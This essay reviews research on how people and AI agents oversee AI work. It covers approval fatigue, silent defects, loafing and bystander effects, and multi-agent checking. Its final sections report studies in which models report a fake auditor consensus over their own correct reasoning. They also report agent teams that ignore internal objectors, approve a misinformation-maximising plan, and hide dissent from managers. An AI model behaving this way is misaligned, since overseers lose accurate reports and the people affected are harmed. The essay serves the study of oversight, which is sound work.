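*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports from users whose agents had caused problems with their files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the action was approved automatically, and in 31, the prompt did not make clear what would happen (a few reports fall in both groups). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows the agent to run whatever the script contains. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't be used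 to estimate how often automatic approval is harmless. They do show two problems that a low catch rate would not distinguish, since a more alert user may stop a command that a tired one would approve, but neither can judge a command whose effects are hidden. At PocketOS, a request to approve the deletion would have helped only if it had shown that the volume held live data, and the agent had guessed that it did not.

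### Careful about code, casual about actions

Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61 percent also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 67 percent of the other developers, a difference that was not statistically significant. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code, so reviewing the code will not reveal it. Only 20 percent of respondents logged or audited their agents' actions.

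This measure includes anyone who approves even one type of action without close review, such as a developer who reads every deletion but not requests for internet access. Respondents approved internet access this way most often (36 percent) and the reading of secret or sensitive files least often (21 percent), though 21 percent is still a lot for an action that can expose a company's passwords. Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line record of what has changed, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without a close look, so the habit of checking code seems to carry over to actions.

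Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. How closely people examined a request depended on how much they trusted the agent, how important the task was, what the consequences could be and how much of a hurry they were in. It is reasonable to check less when the agent is trusted, the task is minor or the possible consequences are small, but being in a hurry doesn't make a command safer. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against software that treats repeated approvals as a settled preference, because someone who keeps approving requests may just be tired.

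People stop more unwanted actions when the conditions are easier. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant. Over a simulated day, the assistant attempted 18 actions involving email, travel and shopping, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action blocked 59.7 percent of the unrequested ones, compared with 13.6 percent in Anthropic's study.

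Several differences could explain the gap. Yan's participants read plain-language descriptions instead of commands, had no work of their own to finish, and spent only about 11 minutes on the session. More than a third of the actions they saw were unrequested, so they were often reminded to pay attention. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, saw a single dangerous prompt among many ordinary ones, which is closer to real work.

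Yan's participants also distinguished between small and large intrusions. They approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight 88 percent of the time, but they approved a public post about the user's travels only 21 percent of the time. Approving the call is hardly over-deference, since many people would welcome it. But 35 percent approved letting the agent read the user's private messages, which is harder to excuse.

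Another 35 participants first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved 67 percent of the unrequested actions the assistant brought to them. They felt no less in control than the other groups. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. However, the comparison with the other groups was exploratory, and Yan recruited some members of this group later than the rest.

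### Errors that pass the checks

Silent defects, such as the missing tax comparison at the lender, are harder to spot than a dangerous command, which a reader can recognise. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how people deal with such defects in a coding agent's work. Each of 36 programmers completed six short Python tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained a defect that made the automatic checks fail in two, and contained a silent defect in two. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functionality, so participants knew that passing them proved little.

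Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a usable result. In 34 of the 43 failures (79 percent), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. They were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect, so a manager could learn almost nothing from asking a programmer how sure they were.

One task shows why checking so often failed. The program had to add up a customer's charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled amounts, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge revealed the error, although a cancelled charge was a sensible thing to test. To find it, a programmer had to test a refund, such as a charge of 50 followed by a refund of 50, and notice that the program reported a balance of 50 instead of zero.

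Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got.

| How far the participant got | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as asking the agent to "check" the code | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it after a relevant test | 26 |
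| Fixed it in another way | 2 |

Participants did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 cases, so laziness is a poor explanation for most of the failures. The largest group ran checks that could not have found the fault. An employer who recorded only whether someone had tested the code would have counted nearly all of these people as diligent.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The longer time includes repairing the defect, so the difference is not evidence that five more minutes would have helped those who missed it. A more telling difference is that successful participants spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Skill in Python also helped. Beginners resolved 17 percent of silent defects and advanced programmers 57 percent, though the groups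 had only six and seven people, respectively. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

A visible failure seemed to make people more vigilant, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50 percent) that came directly after a task whose checks had failed, but only one of 11 (9 percent) when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, from 8 percent resolved on one to 75 percent on another. The difference remained after adjusting for the task, but an experiment this small cannot establish how quickly vigilance fades. Over the whole session, participants did no better on silent defects after seeing a visible failure than before.

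Participants resolved 28 percent of silent defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. They checked about as often as before but chose better tests and understood the results better. Practice may account for part of the gain. Workplaces seldom provide such feedback, because a silent defect may go unnoticed for months.

### Can a better display help?

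If people miss an agent's errors because the record of its work is long and tedious, a clearer record should help them catch more. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The agent, Magentic-UI, browses the web for its user and lists its actions, with summaries and screenshots.

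In the first study, participants used the agent with its ordinary display. One task asked how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of twelve completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of the three found the right answer.

The second study compared three shorter displays of finished work. A flowchart set out the agent's steps, a written summary linked its claims to screenshots, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong or unsupported, participants recognised this 39 percent of the time with the flowchart, 52 percent with the summary and 65 percent with the specification. Each display came with different tasks, so the ranking is uncertain.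 Participants' written justifications for their mistakes are more informative, and show that they often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. But a sensible list of steps is weak evidence that the agent carried out each one correctly.

The third study compared the ordinary display with a combination of the specification and links to the full record. Participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the combination, down from 271. Overall accuracy rose from 72.9 to 77.1 percent, or from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48. But when participants mistakenly accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 for the ordinary display.

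Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations, was −0.65 for the time taken to find errors, 0.18 for accuracy and 0.85 for confidence in those mistaken acceptances. With so few participants, all three estimates are imprecise, and the one for time is compatible with no improvement. The rise in confidence is still worrying for accountability, because a more confident reviewer is less likely to ask a colleague to check. The new display marked a requirement with a green tick even if the agent had only claimed to complete it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks contributed to the false confidence.

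### Spending attention where it counts

If a person checks each request less carefully than the last, asking them about more actions can make a team less safe. The illustrative example below takes its catch rates from the early and late figures in Anthropic's study, and its other numbers are invented.

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day, two of them dangerous. If it asks its user about all 200, the user is tired for most of the day and catches 5 percent of the dangerous ones. The user then stops an average of 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 dangerous actions a day, or one every ten days. Now suppose the agent asks only about the 20 actions that a filter ranks as riskiest, and each dangerous action has a 90 percent chance of being among them. With fewer interruptions, the user catches 17 percent of the dangerous actions they see. They now stop an average of 2 × 0.9 × 0.17 = 0.306 a day, or about three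 every ten days.

Asking less often triples the number of dangerous actions stopped, even though the filter sometimes lets one through unseen. The gain depends entirely on the user becoming more alert. If the catch rate stayed at 5 percent, the shorter list would stop 2 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.09 actions a day, slightly fewer than the longer list. The filter does not have to be very good, because at these catch rates the shorter list does better as long as it includes each dangerous action with a probability above 0.05 ÷ 0.17, or about 0.29. Neither arrangement is safe, since even with the shorter list about 1.7 of the two dangerous actions still go ahead each day.

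Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reached a similar result in a simulation with 125 proposed actions of a coding agent. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each additional review, down to a floor of 20 percent. With a capacity of 25 reviews, the reviewer is 60 percent reliable at the 45th. When this reviewer was sent every action, 57 percent of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42 percent when it was sent 64 percent of all actions.

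Turan states plainly that this result follows from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about real people. The assumption about fresh reviewers is also generous, given that Anthropic's testers missed about 83 percent of dangerous commands even early on. Deciding which actions are "riskiest" is difficult too. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three different reviewers, and the cautious one called 45 of them safe while the pragmatic one called 87 safe. A team that cannot agree on what is dangerous will have trouble building the filter in the example. (The practical remedies come later.)

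### Is light checking simply sensible?

There is a good case for not worrying about much of this deference. If an agent is nearly always right, checking its requests carefully is mostly wasted effort, and people who skim them may be making a reasonable choice.

Suppose that reading a command properly takes half a minute and that one command in 1,000 would do damage. If reading always caught the danger, it would be worth the time if the damage meant losing more than 0.5 ÷ 0.001 = 500 minutes of work, or a little over eight hours. If reading caught only 17 percent of dangerous commands, the loss would have to exceed 500 ÷ 0.17 minutes, or about 49 hours, so a person who is bad at catching errors has less reason to look for them. On these numbers, it makes sense to skim commands that could at worst spoil an afternoon's work and to read any that could delete a company's records.

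Some behaviour fits this account. The 12 people whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said they checked less when little was at stake, and Yan's participants were much stricter about a public post than about a phone call. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code automatically approve everything in about 20 percent of sessions, and that this share rises to over 40 percent with experience. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, about 9 percent of the time compared with 5 percent for new users. They may have switched from approving each step to watching for signs of trouble, rather than stopped supervising. That is a reasonable way to supervise someone who is usually competent, though it works less well for an irreversible command that takes nine seconds.

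In other cases, deference is harder to defend as a good bet. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, the 65 developers of safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did for six of the seven types of action, even though the stakes in their work are higher. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent reported often approving at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. Heavy users probably hear about more incidents and also approve more, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The respondents were volunteers reporting their own behavior, and some may have had protections that made close review unnecessary. But developers who gave their agents more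 autonomy were no more likely to report using safeguards.

The decline in scrutiny over time is partly reasonable. Fifty harmless commands in a row are evidence that the next will be harmless, so it might be sensible to read it less closely. But a single correct task is very little evidence. If the drop from 50 to 9 percent in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues holds up in a larger sample, people relax much faster than an agent's record justifies.

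To decide well whether a light check is enough, people also have to estimate how often the agent is wrong and how likely a light check is to find the error. They may learn the agent's error rate from experience, although they miss many of its mistakes because the defects are silent. They seem to be poor judges of how well their checks work, like the programmers who were confident about code they had not fixed.

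Even when people know the odds, the person who saves the half-minute by skipping a check often doesn't bear the loss. Crane's Saturday of rebuilding bookings was less than 49 hours of work, but adding his customers' losses might bring the total to that much. A developer who counts only their own time may therefore skip a check that the customers would have wanted, and may be more likely to skip it when a colleague or another agent is also checking the work.

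## Does sharing a check with an AI make people try less?

A reviewer may do less because a colleague or an agent is also checking the work. Social psychologists described two forms of this long before AI agents existed. Diffusion of responsibility means that each person feels less obliged to act when others could act too, as when ten colleagues and an agent all see an odd warning and nobody follows it up. Social loafing means that people put less effort into a task done with others than into the same task done alone, as when a reviewer reads a file less closely because an agent has already read it. Approval fatigue differs from both because it can set in even when nobody else is checking. An investigator can trace the careless review to a named person, but may find that following up the warning was nobody's job.

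### Waiting for someone else to act

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) had students in separate rooms discuss personal problems over an intercom. One of the voices was a recording of a student who mentioned being prone to seizures and later seemed to have one. Some students believed that only they could hear the seizure, while others believed that one or four other people could hear it too. Only the victim's microphone was on, so nobody could find out what the others were doing.

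In Darley and Latané's experiment, 85 percent of the students who thought they were the only witness went for help before the victim's voice cut out. With one other witness 62 percent did, and with four others 31 percent. Darley and Latané suggested that the duty to help and the potential blame were spread across the group, and that each student could suppose somebody had already gone. The students who stayed put were still concerned, and many had trembling hands and often asked whether the victim was all right. They knew that others were listening but said it had made no difference to them, so reviewers may be poor judges of whether a colleague's presence affected their own checks.

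If each of *n* witnesses helps with probability *P*, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ. For five witnesses at 31 percent each, this gives 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84 percent, almost the same as for a single witness. The four extra people did not make the victim more likely to get help by the end of the fit, and they made help slower to arrive. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone witnesses had helped, but nobody in the largest groups had.

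The experiment followed the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese in New York, which 38 people reportedly watched without helping. The press reports were inaccurate, but *Bystander Apathy* cites a 2007 review by Manning, Levine and Collins that still considers the research sound. More importantly here, the students believed the other witnesses were human. People may also assume that an AI agent has dealt with a warning, but the experiment did not test this.

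### Working less hard in company

Research on social loafing began early in the twentieth century, when Ringelmann measured how hard people pulled on a rope. People pulling alone averaged 63 kilograms of force, but groups of eight managed only 248 kilograms, less than half the total of eight separate pulls. Some of the shortfall could have come from people pulling at different moments.

In *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979) asked 36 students to shout as loudly as they could while wearing blindfolds and headphones, to separate reduced effort from poor coordination. In some trials, a student thought others were shouting too but was shouting alone. Students reached 82 percent of their solo intensity when they thought they had one partner and 74 percent when they thought they had five. Real groups of six produced 36 percent of their capacity. Latané and colleagues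 attributed about half of the loss in real groups to poor coordination and half to reduced effort.

One of their explanations was that nobody could measure each person's share of the noise, so nobody could give precise credit or blame. If a group of six divides its reward equally, a member whose extra effort earns the group six points gets only one of them.

*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) summarises Karau and Williams's 1993 meta-analysis of research on loafing, which found that people loaf more when nobody can evaluate their individual contribution, when the task seems to have little value, when a co-worker performs well, and when members' contributions duplicate each other. Someone who rechecks a good AI agent's work has a capable partner and a task that usually turns out to be redundant, and often nobody will know how closely they looked. In a study of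 recruiters summarised by the HBS AI Institute, Dell'Acqua similarly warns that workers may "fall asleep at the wheel" when an AI seems too good.

Working in a team can also make people try harder. Hüffmeier, Hertel and colleagues (2021) argue that psychologists came to see lost effort as nearly inevitable partly because they studied it mainly in laboratories. In *On the Boundary Conditions of Effort Losses and Effort Gains*, Hüffmeier, Filusch and colleagues reanalysed 302,576 swimming performances from individual and relay races as evidence that teams can increase effort. Torka, Mazei and Hüffmeier (2021) combined research on effort gains and losses in one meta-analysis, *Together, everyone achieves more-or, less?*. A relay swimmer's time is easy to measure, and no teammate can swim that leg again, whereas the effort of a person who double-checks an agent is usually harder to measure and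 overlaps with the agent's own work.

### After a robot has looked

Cymek and colleagues tested this position by asking 42 students to search pictures of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. Some worked alone. The others received boards that a robot arm called Panda had supposedly inspected, with red squares around the defects it had found. The pictures stayed blurred except inside a small square that participants moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board they uncovered and how long they took.

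Everybody saw the same 320 pictures in four blocks, each containing 24 defects. Panda marked every defect in the first three blocks but missed five in the last. People who worked alone found an average of 4.23 of those five (85 percent), while Panda's partners found 3.30 (66 percent).

A supervisor would not have noticed this difference by checking the activity logs or asking the inspectors. In both groups, people uncovered about nine-tenths of each board and sped up from roughly 19 seconds per picture to 11, with no significant difference between the groups on either measure. Both groups also reported working hard and feeling responsible for the task.

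Cymek and colleagues suggest that Panda's partners kept moving the mouse but paid less attention to what it revealed. However, the researchers did not measure attention, and the rarity of unmarked defects could also explain the misses. People who worked alone had been finding defects throughout the session, but Panda's partners had gone through 240 pictures in which Panda had marked every defect. People tend to miss targets that seldom appear, so the partners may have missed defects while trying as hard as ever. Comparing them with people working alone on boards with equally rare defects would help to separate the two explanations.

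The statistical evidence is also fairly thin. The result rests on five defects, and its p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would narrowly miss the usual threshold of 0.05. Panda only pretended to inspect the boards, although the participants expressed no doubts about it. Nobody in the experiment checked boards after a human, so the experiment cannot show whether a robot makes people less attentive than a human colleague would.

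### After a person has looked

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports two similar experiments on sharing a check with a human partner. Participants searched cloudy images, made to resemble mammograms, for the letter E among Fs. Some worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair.

The first experiment had 60 participants and used "blinded" inspection, in which the second inspector could not see what the first had marked. Neither inspector tried less hard than people working alone. Pairs found 71 percent of the targets, compared with 40 percent for people working alone.

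The second experiment had 57 participants. Second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner, but Cymek had scripted them to be perfect for three blocks and then to miss all nine targets in the fourth.

| Average in the second experiment | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per image | 7.62 | 8.89 | 7.02 |
| Targets found in the last block, out of nine | 3.21 | 4.00 | 3.05 |
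| False alarms in the whole session | 1.58 | 3.84 | 0.42 |

Second inspectors worked significantly faster than first inspectors but not significantly faster than people working alone, so it is unclear whether they were loafing. First inspectors may have taken extra care because they expected someone to see their marks. Second inspectors agreed less strongly that they had worked as hard as they would have alone (5.18 against 6.12 on a seven-point scale, p = 0.051), which suggests that some of them knew they were checking more quickly.

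The human partner's failure may have been easier to notice than the robot's. The scripted human stopped marking anything in the last block, and Cymek thinks this is why second inspectors kept up or slightly increased the area they searched. Panda still marked 19 of 24 defects in its bad block, so it seemed to be working normally. An AI agent that is usually right and sometimes wrong is more like Panda. The tasks also differed in difficulty. Even people working alone found only about a third of the letters in the human partner's last block, so a partner had less room to make things worse.

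Having other work may also matter. In an earlier study by Cymek and Manzey (2022), people checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Second inspectors who saw a reliable partner's ratings checked much less than people working alone and missed more defects, but those who could not see the ratings showed no loafing. This result may be a better guide to how developers supervise agents than the experiments in which people had only one task.

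### Teams that did not slacken

*Idle Minds* (Elshan, De Vreede and colleagues, 2025) reports a series of experiments that found no general tendency for people to loaf when their team includes an AI. The AI's effect on loafing depended on how people perceived its presence and on their knowledge self-efficacy, or confidence in their own knowledge. An average across everyone could therefore hide quite different responses to an AI.

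In *Generative AI as a Teammate*, Matussek, Wendland and Hendriks (2026) had 28 people in seven groups of four brainstorm and evaluate ideas on the chat platform Discord, with help from a chatbot. They concluded that AI does not inherently increase loafing. Some participants left work to the chatbot, but most used it to extend and refine their own ideas. Seven groups are too few to rule out a moderate effect, but the robot experiment was also small, so its result calls for similar caution.

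In an earlier experiment, Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020) had people fill gift bags with cotton balls alone, with a human partner, or with a robot. Participants tended to report the least effort with the robot, but they filled no fewer bags and made no more mistakes.

These findings are compatible with the circuit-board result because the tasks differ in ways Karau and Williams considered important. A new idea adds something to a brainstorm even when the chatbot has already produced ten, but a second inspection adds nothing unless the first inspector missed something, which a good inspector seldom does. The evidence so far suggests that people loaf under particular conditions, not simply because a teammate is artificial. Employers should worry more about loafing when a person rechecks a reliable agent all day than when a person develops ideas with it.

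Loafing is also hard to distinguish from over-deference. An inspector who overlooks an unmarked defect may be trying less hard because a partner shares the work, or may have taken the missing mark as evidence that the board is sound. *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, by Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues, combines the two ideas in the term "algorithmic loafing", which covers people who mindlessly follow a machine's recommendations because they are reluctant to think them through. Hiding the machine's answer until the person has finished would prevent the second kind of mistake but not necessarily the first, because the person would still know that the machine was checking too.

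### How much is a second check worth?

Even a half-hearted second check can be valuable. Suppose a batch of work contains 1,000 errors, an AI catches 90 percent of them, and a person working alone catches 80 percent. The AI misses 100 errors. If the checks are independent, the person is as likely to catch those as any others, so the person finds 80 of them and misses 20, or 2 percent of the original 1,000.

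Now suppose sharing the check makes the person less attentive, so they catch only 60 percent of the errors. The pair then misses 0.1 × 0.4, or 4 percent, of them. Loafing has doubled the missed errors from 20 to 40, but the AI alone would have missed 100 and the careful person alone 200.

The circuit-board figures lead to the same conclusion. The robot, Panda, marked 91 of the 96 defects, and its human partners found an average of 3.3 of the other five. If they left the correct marks alone, fewer than two defects got through. People working alone found about 80 percent of defects, so they missed around 19. A company would therefore miss fewer defects with the robot and a slightly inattentive person than with an attentive person alone.

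This arithmetic counts an error as caught if either member finds it, but many teams let the person overrule the AI. If the person in the example wrongly dismisses one in 20 of the AI's 900 correct warnings, 45 more errors get through, more than the loafing added. A second check can also produce more false alarms. In Cymek's blinded experiment, pairs raised an average of 3.00 false alarms over the session, compared with 1.60 for people working alone. That increase is a minor drawback in cancer screening but perhaps a major one where each false alarm stops a production line.

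### When both miss the same errors

A second check catches fewer errors if the person tends to miss the same ones as the AI. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 errors are hard to spot. The AI catches all 800 easy errors and half of the hard ones, so it still catches 900. The person catches 760 of the easy errors and 40 of the hard ones, so they still catch 800. The 100 errors that the AI misses are now all hard, and the person finds only one hard error in five, so the pair misses 80.

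| Who checks | AI catches | Person catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 900 | – | 100 |
| Careful person alone | – | 800 | 200 |
| Both, independently | 900 | 800 | 20 |
| Both, independently, but the person loafs | 900 | 600 | 40 |
| Both, with the same hard errors | 900 | 800 | 80 |

In this example, the shared weakness adds 60 missed errors and loafing adds 20. With the shared weakness, the person is as careful as before and still catches 80 percent of all errors, but the AI also catches most of those. In the worst case, the person misses every error the AI misses, and the second check removes none of the 100.

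When two checkers miss the same errors, it is often because they relied on the same information. At the lender, Ana could carefully repeat the agent's comparison and still pass the forged payslips. Ben could catch them by looking at the tax records, even if he read less carefully than Ana.

People who check the same material can miss different things. In Cymek's blinded experiment, first inspectors found about 50 percent of the targets and second inspectors about 46 percent. If their misses had been independent, pairs would have found about 73 percent (1 − 0.50 × 0.54), close to the 71 percent they found. But Cymek formed the pairs by combining results from people who had worked separately. Several participants found each target letter, so none was impossible to see, whereas workplace errors can be invisible to everyone who relies on the same document.

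To work out what a reviewer contributes, an employer therefore needs to know how many of the AI's misses the reviewer finds, not just how accurate the AI and the reviewer are. This is harder to measure because somebody has to find the errors the AI missed, including those the reviewer also missed.

### Two signatures on one check

Companies often record that an AI agent and a person both approved a piece of work. An auditor can tell from this record who approved the work, but not whether the person also checked it. Signing by name should discourage loafing if somebody can later judge how carefully the person checked. Usually nobody can, because careful and careless approvals of sound work look the same. The circuit-board experiment suggests that even detailed logs of time and mouse movements may not reveal the difference.

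An employer could get better evidence by planting errors and checking whether reviewers notice the ones an agent has missed. Airport security already plants fake threats in X-ray images so that screeners encounter threats more often.

Darley and Latané expected potential blame to spread through a group along with the duty to act, so a second signature may also make each signer feel less exposed to blame. But people who worked with Panda felt no less responsible than people who worked alone, so a reviewer may sincerely accept responsibility for a check and still do it less well.

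If the lender tells a regulator that an agent and a person examined every loan, the regulator should ask what the person looked at that the agent had not. If Ana answers that she read the agent's summary and found it consistent, then only the agent could have caught a forged payslip, even though both signed off.

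## Do AI agents also leave problems to one another?

Suppose the lender replaces Ana's review with a second AI agent that checks the first one's summaries. The second agent might still pass a forged payslip because the first had approved it, even though no person is there to loaf on the check. Companies now build teams of agents that divide up work and check each other, so they need to know whether adding an agent really adds a check.

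Diffusion of responsibility in people involves a felt duty. Researchers have no good way to tell whether an AI agent feels any, but they can test for the behaviour. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent with teammates allows a harm that it would have stopped alone. An agent with no sense of duty could still fail this test because it copies its peers, keeps to narrow instructions or never sees the problem.

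### Agreeing with a mistaken group

Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, asked three models to find the one correct identification code by following three linked facts through a mass of system records. The prompt also offered a wrong code as a preliminary guess. In some runs the model worked alone. In others, the prompt said that one, two, three or five named AI auditors, none of which existed, would evaluate its answer. When there were two or more auditors, the prompt added that they had all agreed on the wrong code.

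Each run also included a background text from one of three standard AI tests: GAIA (questions for a general assistant), SWE-bench (software problems) or Multi-Challenge (long conversations). With 100 texts from each test and 25 arrangements of auditors, the three models produced 22,500 runs. The models did not attempt the tests' questions, so the results below are the share of codes that were correct, not scores on those tests.

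| Model and background text | No auditors | One | Two | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, GAIA | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.4, SWE-bench | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.4, Multi-Challenge | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GAIA | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, GAIA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Multi-Challenge | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

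The runs with one auditor come closest to a bystander experiment, because the prompt mentioned that somebody else would check the work but didn't include that auditor's opinion. In eight of the nine combinations of model and text, this changed accuracy by no more than 0.04. Accuracy mostly fell when the prompt included a wrong consensus. The experiment is therefore better evidence about conformity, as in Solomon Asch's 1951 studies of people who went along with a group's obvious mistake, than about whether sharing a duty weakens it.

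The exception is GPT-5.4 with the Multi-Challenge texts, where a single silent auditor cut accuracy from 0.98 to 0.25. The model adopted the wrong code in only about 7 percent of those runs, so conformity does not explain most of its failures. This result looks the most like loafing, but it appeared in one of nine combinations, and Shehata and Li do not establish its cause.

The auditors in the experiment were always wrong, so any deference to them counted as failure. In ordinary work, though, two reviewers who agree are often right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never yielded to the auditors, but the experiment cannot show whether it would accept a valid correction. Earlier studies of conformity among AI agents mostly concerned matters of opinion, according to *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), so using a puzzle with a checkable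 answer is still an advance.

GPT-5.4 sometimes seems to have found the right code but reported the auditors' code instead. With SWE-bench texts and two auditors, GPT-5.4's written reasoning got an average of 3.40 out of 5 from a judging model for citing the three facts, but only 23 percent of its answers were correct. Shehata and Li convert the 3.40 to 0.68, subtract 0.23, and treat the remaining 0.45 as a measure of reasoning that the model did and then overrode. This conversion is generous, because reasoning that cites nothing still scores 1. Treating a score of 1 as zero lowers the converted score to 0.60 and the difference to 0.37. The measure doesn't work for the GAIA texts, because GPT-5.4 wrote down almost none of its reasoning, even when it got every code right.

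An agent that adopts its peers' error can report it without expressing doubt, so a company that sends only uncertain answers to a human reviewer would miss it. The company can't rely on a larger panel of agents either. With GAIA texts, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in 64 percent of runs when the prompt named five Gemini auditors and in 87 percent when it named a mixture of models. However, GPT-5.4 did not consistently benefit from auditors of a different make.

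### Eight agents, little more than one

In a group of real AI agents, each extra member may add very little. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compares AI models that debate a question with human groups. The effect is named after a researcher who measured how hard people pull on a rope. The paper fits the formula *N*ᵗ⁻¹ to each member's efficiency in a group of *N*, so the whole group produces *N*ᵗ times as much as one member. For the human groups, *t* was between 0.49 and 0.90, which means eight people would do the work of 2.8 to 6.5. For the AI debates, *t* was at most 0.13, so eight agents would do the work of at most about 1.3.

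Bertalanič and Fortuna call this a structural analogy and do not claim that AI agents loaf. They fit a formula in which the loss comes from correlation between members. Similar models tend to know and miss the same things, so the eighth may have nothing to add however much work it does. Such a team needs a member with different information more than extra effort, as in the case of the person who missed the same errors as the AI.

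### A consultancy staffed by agents

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the work of real agents that divided up a job with that of a single agent using the same model. In ten of the 12 tasks, the agents worked as a consultancy and wrote a business proposal. Each of these tasks was based on a US enforcement case, so one way to make money was to do something a regulator had alleged was unlawful. In the other two tasks, the agents worked as a software team to build a news recommender and a system that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

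The consultancy had managers, specialists such as a cost analyst, and interns who handled tasks such as web searches. They emailed one another, and a communication director wrote the final proposal. In the software team, a project manager split the job among coders, who needed another coder's approval for their work. For the consultancy tasks, the researchers gave the single agent a list of the roles and told it to simulate their discussion, so that both conditions involved some role-playing.

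A language model graded the proposals for business value and for ethics. The ethics rubric came from Anthropic's published constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave. For the software tasks, the researchers ran the finished program and measured, for example, how many sepsis cases it missed and how much it spent per patient. They rescaled all scores to between zero and one.

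Teams of agents running Claude Opus 4.1 scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics than a single agent. In one task, a bank wanted more profit from loans, and its data showed it earned most from poorer households and some minority communities. According to a summary by Shen and colleagues, the single agent refused to target these customers and proposed programmes to improve their financial health, scoring 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. The team proposed finding customers through low-income postcodes and offering them automatic refinancing, scoring 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

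Refusals explain only about 22 percent of the ethics gap between single agents and teams. A refusal earns a perfect ethics score, and single agents refused more often. When Shen and colleagues excluded refusals, the gap fell from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original seven-point scale. They also had people rate 74 proposals without knowing whether a team or a single agent had written them. These raters gave the teams an average of 0.38 and the single agents 0.72. The language model's grades were further apart, at 0.42 and 0.85, so they may overstate the difference, but the human ratings also show one.

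Shen and colleagues attribute the gap to how the teams divided and coordinated their work. An agent that prepared financial projections did not consider whom the loans might harm, because its instructions covered only the projections. Some agents with broader roles objected, but other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one run of the news task, a coder approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation, although its own design was more balanced. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work.

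In the loan task, some objections made it into the final proposal, but only as advice to document a business justification in case regulators asked. A manager who read the proposal would learn that the practice was legally risky, but not that team members had objected to it.

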